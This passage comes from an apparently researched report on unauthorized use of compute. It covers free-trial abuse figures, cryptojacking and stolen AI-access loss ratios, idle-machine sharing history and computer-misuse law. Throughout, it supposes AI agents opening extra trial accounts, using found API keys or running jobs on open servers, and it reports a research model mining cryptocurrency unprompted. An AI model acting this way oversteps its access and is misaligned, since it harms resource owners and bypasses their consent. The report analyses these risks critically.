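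Saving money is only one reason people buy from resellers. Okta notes that users in China often can't get direct access to leading American models, and that some buyers want to avoid giving personal information. A count of fake accounts therefore doesn't measure how many people were trying to pay less.

### How common trial abuse is

Most of the published figures come from Stripe, which processes payments for many AI companies. Stripe sells software that detects abuse, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize the problem, but it can also see patterns across companies that no single provider could.

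According to Hou and colleagues, a Stripe analysis from March 2026 found suspected multi-account abuse in 7.4% of sign-ups at AI companies. Stripe's April talk, *How AI changes the fight against fraud*, put the figure at 14%. In May, Bakouch's *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* reported more than one in six. The rate may really have doubled in two months, but some of the increase may come from better detection or a broader definition, because Stripe was also introducing a new check at sign-up and described what it counted in slightly different ways.

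Stripe's growth figures for trial abuse also vary. Lin and Wang, in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse*, reported that the company's models detected 6.2 times more abusive trials from November 2025 to February 2026. Sands cited a fourfold increase over six months. Subscription Insider's *Stripe’s AI Commerce Launches Put New Pressure on Subscription Checkout* reported the company's statement that abuse had more than doubled in six months. All three figures indicate rapid growth, and they may cover different periods, but they are too inconsistent to support a forecast.

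One person opened more than 86,000 accounts at a fast-growing AI company and never made a legitimate payment. Lin and Wang reported that Stripe blocked more than 550,000 risky trials at four AI companies in two months, saving them an estimated $4.4 million in computing costs. That is about $8 per trial, less than a third of the $25 in Sands's example, so the cost of abuse depends heavily on how much a provider gives away.

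Okta recorded over 105,000 automated attempts to sign up at an AI video company that offered free trials. *Free tokens for sale* dates these attempts from June 2023 to July 2026, but Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes a one-month period in 2026. The average would be fewer than 100 attempts a day over the three years, compared with about 3,500 a day over one month.

### How providers respond

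In 2025, staff at Cursor held an emergency meeting about free trials. People could start one without a payment card, and running the models for trial users cost nearly as much as, or even more than, running them for some groups of paying customers.

Cursor began requiring a card. This put off fewer genuine customers than it had feared, but the abuse continued, and the company eventually dropped trials. A new user can now pay $20 a month or choose a free plan that allows, in Witt's estimate, a few minutes of use. Cursor also applies more than 200 screening rules through Stripe's software.

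Mistakes had also become more expensive. Witt said in Stripe's talk that a request to Cursor's agent used to run for about ten seconds and cost 2 or 3 cents. Some requests now run for 20 or 30 minutes, and a single request can cost $100. Cursor had to end its policy of not charging for failed requests after users found a way to exploit it. Stripe's *How to prevent free trial abuse in SaaS and AI products* recommends that companies require a payment method or verification before unlocking agent features on a trial account.

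Payment cards are an imperfect test of whether someone is a new customer, because one person can have several. These can include virtual cards, card numbers that a bank or payment company issues for online use and that may expire quickly. A provider could refuse all virtual cards, but Sands said they make up about 15% of legitimate card transactions at AI companies.

Screening software assesses each case separately, but it also makes mistakes. Stripe says its models flag an average of 155,000 trials a day as fraudulent, and that 95% of the trials they flag are fraudulent. If that rate applies to all flagged trials, the models flag about 7,750 genuine ones a day. Whether those users lose access depends on how each provider responds to the flag.

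An identity check is the most direct way to enforce a limit of one allowance per person. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would ask some new users for a government-issued ID and a live selfie, according to Okta. Okta recommends passkeys, which replace a password with a cryptographic key on the user's device, because they make it more expensive to create accounts in bulk. It had not seen passkeys in any of the sign-up fraud it tracked, perhaps partly because fraudsters choose services that don't require them.

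Hou and colleagues recommend that providers check eligibility when a request reaches the model as well as at sign-up, and watch for accounts that appear to be working together. This could catch a person who opened several accounts for legitimate reasons and later began to combine the accounts' allowances.

A provider can also stop offering free plans. Heroku announced in August 2022 that it would do so from November 28, saying that its product, engineering and security teams were spending "an extraordinary amount of effort" on fraud and abuse. It also said it wanted to concentrate on customers who ran important services, so abuse may not have been the only reason. Unit 42 later found that the group behind PURPLEURCHIN had been using Heroku since at least November 2021, which makes it a plausible contributor, but Heroku named no particular group. The announcement came two months before Sysdig's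 report on PURPLEURCHIN, so publicity from the report did not prompt it.

### Who loses when free plans shrink

When Heroku announced the end of its free tier, its paid plans started at $7 a month for running an application and $9 a month for a database. A small site that needed both would cost $16 a month. That would be a minor expense for a business, but a teacher with 30 students who each needed such a site would pay $480 a month. RedMonk's *The End of Heroku's Free Tier* (2022) describes how students, educators, nonprofits and hobbyists had relied on the free plan to put their work online.

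Heroku promised a programme for students and nonprofits and offered credits to selected open-source projects. Such programmes can protect some of the people who lose most, but users have to apply and the provider has to decide who qualifies. They can also attract abuse, as happened when miners used free online courses. People who fit no category, such as adults teaching themselves to program, may get nothing.

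Abuse of free tiers can also hurt paying customers. Morin warned that it raises a provider's expenses, which can lead to higher prices, and that heavy illicit use could slow the service for everyone. In TechTarget's report, Michael Clark of Sysdig similarly predicted that most legitimate users would not notice the mining directly but would be affected when providers raised prices or withdrew free tiers.

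The person who claims an extra allowance bears almost none of this later cost. Suppose a provider with 100,000 free users loses $25 to a second trial and recovers the money by reducing everyone's allowance equally. Each user loses a fortieth of a cent's worth of service, while the person who took the trial gains $25. An agent that counts only its operator's costs would see a large saving and an insignificant loss. If 20,000 people did the same, the provider would lose $500,000, and everyone's allowance would shrink by $5.

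Losses from abuse also limit how much a provider can offer new users it trusts. Witt said that the more fraud Cursor can stop before sign-up, the more generous it can be to legitimate users. Abuse that looks like a transfer from a wealthy company to someone with less money may therefore reduce the free access available to other people who need it.

### When an agent can open the account

Filling in sign-up forms takes time, which has given providers some protection without any effort on their part. Suppose a free allowance is worth $5 and opening another account takes ten minutes. A person who values their time at $30 an hour would gain nothing, because those ten minutes are also worth $5. If an agent could open the account for 20 cents, its operator would gain $4.80.

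This also makes smaller allowances less effective as a defence. Cutting the allowance from $5 to $4 would discourage the person in this example, but the provider would have to cut it below 20 cents to discourage someone with an agent. An allowance that small would be of little use to genuine customers. Checks that limit each person to one allowance would then matter more than its size.

The PURPLEURCHIN group had to build software to automate sign-up, and Morin told TechTarget that this took a lot of effort before the group could benefit. That effort makes sense only for someone who wants a very large number of accounts. A general-purpose agent could spare its operator the work, so a person with one small job might find a single extra trial worthwhile. Abuse by many people who each open two or three accounts could be harder to detect than abuse by one person with 86,000, because fewer links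 would connect the accounts.

This prediction is based on costs, and the published figures can't yet confirm it. They don't separate accounts opened by hand from those opened by scripts or agents, or show whether an agent's operator had asked it to save money. Bakouch said in Stripe's talk that fraudsters use generative AI to produce convincing sign-up details, which makes older warning signs less reliable. This is evidence that AI helps people who already intend to commit fraud.

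Rules specifically for agents that open accounts are hard to find. Hou and colleagues' five categories of restriction cover extra accounts and automated use of a service, but not whether an agent may fill in the sign-up form. Where the terms limit an offer to one per person, the most sensible reading is that an agent's sign-up counts as its operator's, because otherwise anyone could get around the limit by having an agent sign up.

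Stripe's approach to automated purchases separates agents acting for customers from malicious bots. Bakouch describes a score that estimates the likelihood that a malicious bot made a payment, which a business can use to enforce its rules. This distinction helps with stolen cards and bulk buying, but it doesn't identify customers who sign up for a second trial. A research group that has already had a trial could authorize its agent to sign up again with the group's real name and a valid card. To detect this, the provider needs to know whom the agent represents and what that person or organization has already received.

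An operator can address part of the problem, for example by limiting how many free resources a task may hold and telling the agent to report when an allowance runs out instead of looking for another account. The research group could then ask the cloud company for academic credit or a trial extension. This would take longer than opening another account, and the company might refuse, but the company paying for the compute would make the decision.

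## Cryptojacking and stolen AI access: who pays and who gains

Unlike a company that offers free trials, the owner of a hijacked cloud account never chose to give compute away, and often learns of the cost from a bill. Criminal hijacking cases provide the best available figures on how much unauthorized use costs an owner, how much of that value the hijacker gets, and how long the use continues before someone stops it.

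### Why mining pays when someone else buys the compute

Cryptocurrency miners perform calculations that keep a currency's records secure, and receive new coins in return. Miners around the world compete for the same coins, so a person who rents ordinary cloud machines at full price usually spends far more than they earn. *The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022) reports tests that Lang's team at Sysdig ran on many configurations of rented AWS machines. Mining one coin of Monero, a currency that is hard to trace, cost a median of about $11,000, when the coin was worth about $200.

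An honest customer would therefore have lost about $10,800 on every coin. A thief mining on someone else's account would have gained $200, minus the cost of breaking in and managing the machines. The loss ratio compares the two sides:

loss ratio = owner's cost ÷ taker's gain

Miners who pay for their own machines profit only if their ratio of cost to revenue is below 1. A thief can profit at almost any ratio because the machines' owner pays the cost. For the same reason, a thief has little reason to look for efficient machines.

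Lang used this approach to estimate the damage done by TeamTNT, which had been breaking into cloud machines since 2019 and may have been one person. Sysdig found ten of TeamTNT's Monero wallets and traced about 40 coins, worth a little over $8,100, to them. Mining those coins would have cost the victims about $11,000 each, or more than $430,000 in total. Sysdig's *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* (2022) expressed this loss ratio as $1 of profit for every $53 billed to a victim.

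Sysdig estimated the $430,000 from its own tests rather than from victims' bills. TeamTNT probably had other wallets, so the total may be too low, but finding them would barely change the ratio because each extra coin adds to both the victims' costs and the attackers' earnings. The price of Monero matters more, and at $400 a coin the ratio would have been about 27. The estimate also assumes that victims paid extra for every hour of mining. Companies were probably already renting some of the hijacked machines, in which case the mining slowed their work without adding much to the bill. Sysdig sells cloud security software and benefits from alarming figures, although Lang published enough of the method for readers to check the arithmetic.

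A criminal case in New York gives a much lower ratio. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, in *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, Charles O. Parks III defrauded two cloud providers of more than $3.5 million worth of computing and mined nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency. That is a little over $3.50 of computing for each dollar mined. The mining took place in 2021, and Parks was sentenced in August 2025 to a year and a day in prison.

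Coin prices, hardware and the method of counting can all change the ratio. Lang notes that mining with graphics chips would be more lucrative, but most cloud machines don't have them. The PURPLEURCHIN group made $137 from about $103,000 of GitHub's services, a ratio of about 750. The figure of 53 is an estimate for one operation at one coin price, so it would be a mistake to apply it to cryptojacking in general.

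### How AI access changes the return

When the owner pays $53 for every $1 the taker earns, about 98% of the owner's spending is lost in converting compute into cryptocurrency. Stolen access to an AI model needs no such conversion, because the taker can use the model directly or sell the access to people who already want it. Unit 42 points out that a reseller who bought access at full price and sold it at a discount would lose money, which is why many resellers use stolen credentials.

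The size of the discount gives a rough loss ratio. If a reseller charges 50% of the official price and the victim pays all of it, the victim loses $2 for every $1 the reseller takes in. In general:

loss ratio for resale = 1 ÷ (1 − discount)

*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a marketplace that offered access to more than 30 AI providers at discounts of 40% to 60%, which gives a ratio between 1.7 and 2.5. The table shows what a taker could gain from $10,000 of someone else's compute at different ratios. It leaves out the taker's expenses and assumes a reseller sells everything.

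| How the taker uses $10,000 of compute | Approximate gain | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Mining, at Lang's 2022 estimate | $190 | 53 |
| Mining, as in the Parks case | $2,900 | 3.5 |
| Reselling AI access at a 40% to 60% discount | $4,000 to $6,000 | 1.7 to 2.5 |
| Using AI access the taker would otherwise have bought | $10,000 | 1 |

A low ratio means less value goes to waste, but it also makes theft more rewarding. Someone who can earn $5,000 from a stolen account has a much stronger reason to steal it than someone who can earn $190. This fits Google's prediction that criminals will favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking (reported in Muncaster, 2026, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*).

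Buyers gain too. A person who pays a reseller $50 for access that officially costs $100 saves $50 if they would otherwise have paid full price. If they would not have bought it at that price, they gain less than $50, and more of the value is wasted.

### Google's cases and the market in stolen access

Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2, 2026) draws on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In the largest cases, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million in total before the victim cut off access, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). The victims included banks, retailers, technology companies and transport firms.

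In Google's best-documented case, a reseller sold unlimited access for about $60 a month. Comparable legitimate plans cost $100 to $250, according to Duggan (2026) in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking*. The reseller made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of almost $1 million.

Because the plan was unlimited, the loss ratio depends on how much its customers used. The ratio is 10 for a customer whose calls would have cost $600 a month at official prices. The reseller would have needed nearly 17,000 monthly subscriptions to take in as much as the victim lost. Neither the reseller nor its customers had a financial reason to limit use, because the reseller didn't pay for the calls and the customers paid a fixed price.

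Google selected the cases behind these figures. Duggan notes that Google didn't give the number of victims or the total loss, so nobody can calculate an average from the figures. Google, Duggan's company and Unit 42, which reports responding to cases with nearly $1 million in charges, all sell security services. That gives them a commercial reason to publicize their worst cases, but they also see incidents that victims would prefer to keep private.

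Cohen and Fogel's figures instead measure attacks on honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to attract and record intruders. Cohen and Fogel work for Pillar Security, another company that sells protection for AI systems. Their honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. Cohen and Fogel also traced a supply chain with separate roles for finding exposed AI services, testing them and selling access.

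The 35,000 sessions targeted decoys, so they can't show how much such attacks cost victims or how often similar attacks succeed elsewhere. The count may also overstate that marketplace's activity, because by late January 60% of the attack traffic came from a separate campaign that seemed aimed more at reaching companies' internal systems than at using their models. The sessions are still good evidence that people search continually for unguarded AI services, so an owner who leaves one open for a few days can't assume that nobody will find it.

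Criminals were already stealing AI access on a smaller scale in 2024, when Sysdig estimated that a victim could lose about $46,000 a day. In July 2024 it saw a burst of 80,000 calls in three hours, which cost a victim $24,000 to $30,000, according to MSSP Alert, a news site for security companies. Google's figure of over $100,000 suggests that Sysdig's daily estimate is now too low for the worst cases. The two figures don't establish a trend, though, because Sysdig estimated possible losses, while Google reported charges that Mandiant observed.

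### A formula for the owner's loss

The owner's loss depends on how fast the taker runs up charges and how long it takes someone to end the theft:

loss = average spending rate × time until someone stops it

An owner can stop it only after noticing, so the time to detection usually accounts for most of the second term.

In March 2026, a thief stole a key that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, used for its account with an AI developer. The key was on a researcher's personal cloud machine, where a programming error had switched off the login check on an app. Over three weeks, the thief used about $600,000 worth of model calls (METR, 2026). At that average rate, the loss would have been about $28,600 if METR had noticed after one day.

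The published accounts leave the timing of Google's case unclear. Duggan links the 500,000 calls and the $1 million bill to the same reseller. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports the calls and the bill separately and does not say that the whole bill arose in those eight hours. If it did, charges accrued at about $125,000 an hour. At $100,000 a day, the bill would have taken about ten days to accrue.

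The slower version fits the price per call better. A bill of $1 million for 500,000 calls would mean $2 a call, compared with 30 to 38 cents in the 2024 burst that Sysdig saw. The faster version is possible, because long requests to an expensive model can cost $2 or more. But if charges had reached $1 million in eight hours, Google would probably have emphasized that instead of "$100,000 in a single day".

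The table compares these cases with that of a small software business whose owner reported on Reddit that an API key had been stolen. The business normally spent $180 a month on Google's Gemini models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*.

| Case | Loss | Time | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's reseller case, if the calls produced the whole bill | Almost $1 million | Under 8 hours | About $125,000 an hour |
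| Google's reseller case, if charges built up at $100,000 a day | Almost $1 million | About 10 days | About $4,200 an hour |
| METR | About $600,000 | 3 weeks | About $1,200 an hour |
| Small software business | $82,314 | 48 hours | About $1,700 an hour |

METR lost seven times as much as the software business because the theft lasted longer, even though its thief spent more slowly. The software business's loss of $41,000 a day was thousands of times its usual spending, while $28,600 a day did not stand out at METR, which regularly ran large tests.

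Cryptojacking normally produces charges much more slowly than reselling stolen AI access. A hijacked machine that costs $2.50 an hour would take about 46 years to run up a bill of $1 million, and a thousand such machines would take about 17 days. A cryptojacker therefore needs many machines for a long time to do as much damage as a reseller can with one stolen key. An owner who checks for unusual activity once a week might prevent most of the cost of a mining operation but catch an AI reseller far too late.

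When losses grow this quickly, a spending limit is more useful than an alert. At $125,000 an hour, a one-day lag in billing data could cost the owner $3 million. Business Standard (2026) reported an incident, investigated by the security company CrowdStrike, in which a thief sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service began to slow them down. Many of the requests seemed to come from the thief's own customers.

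Spending limits don't always hold, however. An Australian consultant had a budget of about $7 on a Google Cloud account and woke up to a bill of about $18,400. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*, the charges also went past a $1,400 spending cap.

### Why owners notice small or scattered use late

Owners detect misuse by comparing current activity with what they expect. If an account normally costs between $9,000 and $11,000 a month, an extra $300 falls within the usual variation. The owner would have to examine individual calls to discover the misuse, and few people do that without a reason. How long misuse goes undetected therefore depends on its size relative to the owner's normal activity, which explains how METR's much larger loss could go unnoticed.

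METR gave three reasons for its delay. Staff were accustomed to heavy usage and frequent error messages. The internal dashboard did not show everyone the requests that the AI developer had refused for exceeding the account's rate limit. The developer had also given METR free credits, so there was no growing bill to attract attention, and METR could not set a spending limit on the key.

An owner who pays nothing for a resource has little reason to watch it, so free resources can make owners as well as agents careless. Trial credit, research grants and allowances that come with other products can all go unwatched for this reason.

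Mining is also easier to detect than stolen AI use. Sysdig's researchers told MSSP Alert that mining keeps a processor unusually busy, which monitoring software can detect easily. A stolen AI call looks like any other, and legitimate users differ widely in how many they make. In several of Google's cases, according to Sugue, the victim had never turned on the AI service that the thief used, so the victim's staff had no reason to check its cost.

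Billing practices further delay detection. Unit 42 explains that many AI providers don't cap account usage, because a cap might interrupt a customer's work, and that they bill at regular intervals. If the owner first notices the misuse on a monthly bill, it may have gone on for up to a month.

Misuse is less likely to be investigated when it is spread over many owners. If 1,000 accounts each lose $300 in a month, the total is $300,000, but no single owner loses enough to justify an investigation. A provider can compare activity across accounts, so it is better able to see the pattern. But it earns money from every paid call, so it has the most incentive to look when it expects to refund the charges.

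### Who finally pays

The loss from stolen AI access can fall on someone other than the account holder. An AI developer had donated METR's credits, so the developer, not METR, bore the cost of the $600,000 of stolen calls. That figure is a retail price, so the calls probably cost the developer less. If the developer was short of machines at the time, the theft could also have slowed service for other customers.

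A victim with an ordinary commercial account is in a worse position. Unit 42 says that these victims have very little chance of recovering the money and that the charges could bankrupt a small business. The owner of the software business feared bankruptcy unless Google waived the $82,314 bill, which equalled about 38 years of the business's normal spending. A provider that waives a bill takes on the loss and may recover it through higher prices, as with the abuse of free trials.

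The loss ratio excludes the hours that staff spend replacing keys and investigating the break-in, as well as any harm done if the intruder also reads private data. METR believes its thief saw nothing sensitive, but it still had to wipe the researcher's laptop, pay outside consultants to check the findings and tighten its security rules. The owner can therefore lose more than the thief gains even when the calculated ratio is 1.

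### What carries over to agents

People directed the theft in all these cases, though software did much of the work. METR reports that a second group relied heavily on agents to look for weaknesses when it tried and failed to break into METR's systems in May 2026. The cases show what happens to the costs once someone takes compute, but not how often an agent would take it on its own.

The loss ratio applies to a cost-minimizing agent with little change. In the earlier worked example, an agent that took 80 hours without permission saved its operator $200 and cost the machine's owner $200, a ratio of 1. If it let a free machine run for 500 hours instead of buying 100 hours, it would save its operator $250 and cost the owner $1,250, a ratio of 5. This waste resembles the thief's indifference to efficiency, but the agent need not wish to harm anyone.

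The delay in noticing also applies here, and may be longer. If the research group's agent used the other department's key for $300 worth of model calls, and that department's bill normally varied by more than $300, the department might never find out. A small chance of discovery would also make any penalty a weaker deterrent.

Motive is the largest difference. A reseller can sell as much access as it can steal, so it has no natural stopping point, while an agent with 200,000 pages to read needs no more compute once it has read them. The million-dollar cases are therefore a poor guide to what one agent would cost an owner, though many agents doing small jobs could still cost owners a lot in total.

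An agent also has no obvious reason to turn compute into money, although ROME, a research model, began mining cryptocurrency during its training without being told to. An operator could create a reason by scoring an agent on its net cost, meaning its bill minus any income. Mining on someone else's machine would then improve the score even if the machine's owner lost $53 for every $1 the agent gained, because the score would not include the owner's loss.

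Criminals also know that they are stealing. One of the attackers Sugue describes watched the victim's billing page to measure the cost of the theft. By contrast, an agent that finds a key in a shared folder may not know whose it is, and may reasonably wonder whether it is there for anyone to use. A label with the owner's name and the permitted uses would not stop a thief, but it could be enough to keep an agent that is trying to follow the rules from misusing the key.

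An agent's operator is also usually easier to identify than a thief. If the other department did notice the extra $300, the university could trace the calls to the research group, ask for the money back and change the agent's instructions. But the department would still have had no say in the use of its account, and if it had run out of budget in the meantime, a refund might not make up for the work it had to postpone.

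## Open services and idle machines: why reachable does not mean offered

A thief who resells stolen AI access leaves the owner with a bill. It is harder to see whom an agent harms by using an idle machine. The open server on the university network might sit unused from six in the evening until nine the next morning. If the research group's agent processed its scanned pages overnight and finished before anyone arrived, the owner might never notice. Because the server would otherwise have been idle, the agent can seem to have gained something without harming anyone.

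### What an idle machine costs its owner when someone uses it

Electricity is the easiest cost to estimate. Suppose the server draws an extra 400 watts while it runs the model, and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The owner then pays 6 cents per hour, or $4.80 for 80 hours. In the earlier worked example, the same 80 hours were valued at their rental price of $200. Heavy use also wears out fans and storage drives a little faster, but an owner who replaces machines every few years may never notice. The intuition that using an idle machine costs its owner nothing is therefore nearly right for a machine that the owner has bought outright and doesn't need that night.

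Using an idle machine costs its owner money if the machine is metered. Many cloud services shut down when nobody is using them and charge only while they handle requests, so the owner pays the full price of any work a stranger sends. An agent connecting from outside usually can't tell whether the machine it has found is metered.

The agent also can't tell why the machine is idle or how long it will stay that way. The owner may come back at 2 a.m. to meet a deadline. Some organizations keep a spare server running in case the main one fails, and a spare busy with a stranger's job may be too slow when they need it.

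Finding out what happened also costs money. An administrator who sees that a machine ran hard all night has to consider whether someone broke in. Two hours of investigation at $60 an hour would cost $120, or 25 times as much as the electricity. The theft from METR led to a wiped laptop and a consultants' bill. The research group is also at risk, because whoever controls an open server may be able to read everything the agent sends to it, including the group's pages.

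Some philosophers would object to the overnight job even if it cost the owner nothing. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who naps in someone's bed while the owner is out, does no damage and leaves no trace. Most people think the stranger has wronged the owner, and Ripstein argues that this is because the owner is entitled to decide who uses the bed. Someone who thinks only harm matters will reject this explanation, but would still have to rely on the agent's estimate of the harm, and the agent can't see the owner's bill or plans.

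A low cost to the owner is also a good reason to ask. If 80 hours cost the owner $4.80 and would cost the research group $200 elsewhere, any price in between leaves both better off. At $20, the group saves $180 and the owner makes $15.20. Many owners would lend the machine for free. But asking takes time, and for a job of a few minutes, that may be more time than the compute is worth. Computer scientists dealt with this decades ago by asking owners once, for all future jobs.

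### The Xerox PARC worms

Around 1980, Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) had more than 100 Alto computers on one network, and many of them ran a memory test overnight. In *The "Worm" Programs*, Shoch and Hupp (1982) describe how they put these machines to use. They used "worm" to mean a program that ran across several machines and replaced any it lost.

To grow, the worm sent a query to a machine, and the memory test running there replied that the machine was free. The worm then requested a restart, and the machine loaded a copy of the worm over the network. Nothing could force a machine to restart, because it had to accept the request. When the worm finished with a machine, it reloaded the memory test. The researchers left out software for writing to a machine's own disk, because a user might have left a disk in the drive and they considered writing on it "a profoundly antisocial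 act".

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines. By morning, dozens had crashed. When someone restarted the memory test on one of them, the worm soon took over the machine and crashed it again. Some of the machines that might still have been running the worm were in locked rooms. Shoch and Hupp had included an emergency stop, a special message that made every copy halt. It stopped the worm but left 100 dead machines around the building. Shoch and Hupp suspected that one copy had become corrupted, though they never confirmed it.

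Worms could also grow even when the program was undamaged. If a fault split the network between the two machines running a worm, each would treat the other as lost and load the worm onto a replacement, so four machines would be running it once the network recovered. The researchers later added a separate program that monitored the worms and could shrink them or shut them down.

Permission at PARC was informal. Shoch and Hupp wrote that the worms depended on the cooperation of the machines' users, who needed some confidence in the people writing the programs. Those users worked in the same building as the programmers and knew whom to complain to. The owner of an open server who finds an unknown agent's job on it has no such relationship with whoever runs the agent, and has no stop message to send to end the job.

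### Condor and volunteer computing

Researchers at the University of Wisconsin made the owner's position much more explicit. In *Condor*, Litzkow, Livny and Mutka (1988) described a system that ran background jobs on idle workstations while interfering as little as possible with their owners. *Experience With The Condor Distributed Batch System*, a later paper by Litzkow and Livny, lists the owner's right to the machine as the first design principle.

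Condor treated a workstation as idle when its processor load was low and nobody had touched the keyboard or mouse for at least 15 minutes. Owners could change both settings. Condor stopped any job it was running on the workstation as soon as someone pressed a key. It could save the job's progress and move it to another machine, so the person who had submitted it lost little from the interruption.

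Of the approximately 70 workstations the researchers monitored, roughly 70% would have been idle at a typical moment without Condor, and 43% were idle with it. Over 90 weeks the system supplied more than 6,000 days of processor time, which Litzkow and Livny equated with buying and maintaining at least ten more workstations.

Of some 200 owners, about five refused to take part. Another five noticed interference, so the researchers set Condor to wait two hours instead of 15 minutes on their machines. The other 95% did not complain, although some may not have known what to look for. This is fair evidence that owners will often share when they keep control, which weakens the argument that an agent should skip asking because owners would refuse.

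Sharing machines still took work. Owners sometimes blamed Condor for slowing their machines, and someone who knew the system in detail had to work out what had happened. Most of the complaints turned out to have another cause. If an agent uses a machine without telling anyone, the owner has to investigate any slowdown alone.

Volunteer computing extended the idea to strangers. SETI@home, which began in 1999, used volunteers' home computers to search radio-telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. Its creators at the University of California, Berkeley later built BOINC, a platform that lets volunteers choose among many scientific projects. A volunteer installs the software, decides when it may run and how much of the processor it may use, and can pause or remove it at any time. BOINC projects commonly tell volunteers to run the software only on computers they own or have the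 owner's permission to use.

In Condor and BOINC, the machine's owner agrees to the work, keeps priority over the machine and can stop the work. PARC's worms met these conditions more loosely, and the crash showed why being able to stop the work matters. A missing password does not mean that the owner has agreed, and it does not give the owner priority or a way to stop the work.

### The prosecution of David McOwen

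David McOwen was a computer technician at DeKalb Technical Institute, a state-run college in Georgia. In 1998, according to Harrison (2001), he learned about distributed.net, a nonprofit that used donated processing power to test the strength of an encryption method. He connected some of the college's computers to the project. The cause was respectable and the program used spare capacity, but the computers belonged to the college.

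Georgia prosecutors charged McOwen with computer theft and trespass, which carried a possible total of 120 years in prison. In January 2002, he pleaded guilty to eight felony counts, seven of trespass and one of theft. According to the Georgia Attorney General's *Attorney General Announces Plea and Sentence in State Computer Crime Case* (2002), he received a year's probation on each count and had to pay the college $2,100 in restitution and do 80 hours of community service away from computers. Bonisteel (2002), in *Criminal Charges Settled In Distributed-Computing Case*, called the $2,100 a fine, but the state's announcement is the better authority.

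Because the case ended in a plea, the question of whether running such a program is theft never went to trial. The gap between the threatened and actual sentences also makes the case a poor guide to what anyone else would face. It is more useful as an example of a mistake that agents could easily repeat. McOwen's job let him install software on the machines, but only the college had the right to donate their processing power. Similarly, an operator may give an agent an administrator's password to maintain a group of servers. The password would also let the agent run the research group's job on them, but no one has asked it to do more than maintain them.

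### How many AI servers are open

Ollama is free software for running AI models on one's own machine. In September 2025, the internet-scanning company Censys found about 10,600 Ollama servers that anyone on the internet could reach. It sent each server two short test prompts, and about 1,500 servers (14%) answered at least one (Censys, *Ollama Drama*, 2025).

In January 2026, a joint analysis by Censys and SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, counted 175,000 exposed servers, nearly a third of them in China, according to SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread*. The analysis collected observations over most of a year, so it would include servers that were online only briefly, and it might count a machine twice if its address changed. The difference between this total and the earlier one therefore doesn't show that the number of exposed servers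 grew sixteenfold in four months.

Neither count measures how many owners meant to offer their servers to the public. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, so somebody usually has to change a setting before outsiders can connect. That person may have only wanted to use the model from a laptop in another room, so the change is weak evidence that the owner meant to let strangers use it. Censys itself thought these servers should not be publicly accessible.

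In the larger study, 48% of the servers supported tool calling, which can let a model run code or retrieve data. Besides using a stranger's processor time, an agent that sends a request to one of these servers might set off actions on the stranger's system that neither the agent nor its operator expected.

### What the law says about each grade of access

Using free compute within its terms (grade one) raises no access problem. Signing up for a second trial (grade two) is usually a contract matter at first, and the provider can close the account and perhaps claim what it is owed. In the United States, whether it is also a computer crime depends on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 law against accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding the access one has.

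The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Court held that he did not exceed his authorized access, because he was allowed to use the database and only his purpose was improper. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down. In a footnote, it left open whether only a technical barrier can block access or whether a contract or policy can do so too.

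After *Van Buren*, a person who openly breaks a provider's rules about the purpose of an account is less likely to have violated the CFAA. But someone who gives false details to obtain compute may still be committing fraud under other laws. Charles Parks, the cryptocurrency miner sentenced in New York, pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

Unguarded compute (grade three) is the least certain category in American law. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, reasoned that the CFAA's ban on access "without authorization" probably doesn't apply to web pages open to everyone. An operator might argue that the same reasoning covers a server without a password. But LinkedIn's public profiles were there for people to read, whereas the owner of an open model server may never have meant to make it public. hiQ was also collecting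 information rather than running its own computations on LinkedIn's servers.

The size of the harm can matter in a civil case. A private owner who sues under the CFAA generally has to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Electricity worth $4.80 is far below that threshold, although the cost of investigating the intrusion can count towards it. California's Supreme Court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that a claim for trespass to a computer system requires some damage or impairment. Harmlessness is therefore some defence to a claim for compensation, but a weaker one to a state criminal charge, as McOwen found.

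In the United Kingdom, accessing a computer without permission can be an offence even if no password or other barrier protects it. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorized and the person knows it. Access is unauthorized when the person neither has the right to control it nor has the consent of someone who does. A separate communications law covers using a neighbour's open Wi-Fi, and in 2005 a London court fined a man £500 for doing this.

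Using someone else's credentials without permission (grade four) is the clearest case in both countries, because the user has bypassed a login check. Cases are uncertain when the account holder has agreed but the company running the service has not.

### Amazon v. Perplexity and the user's permission

The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use Amazon's store. Perplexity went ahead and declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law.

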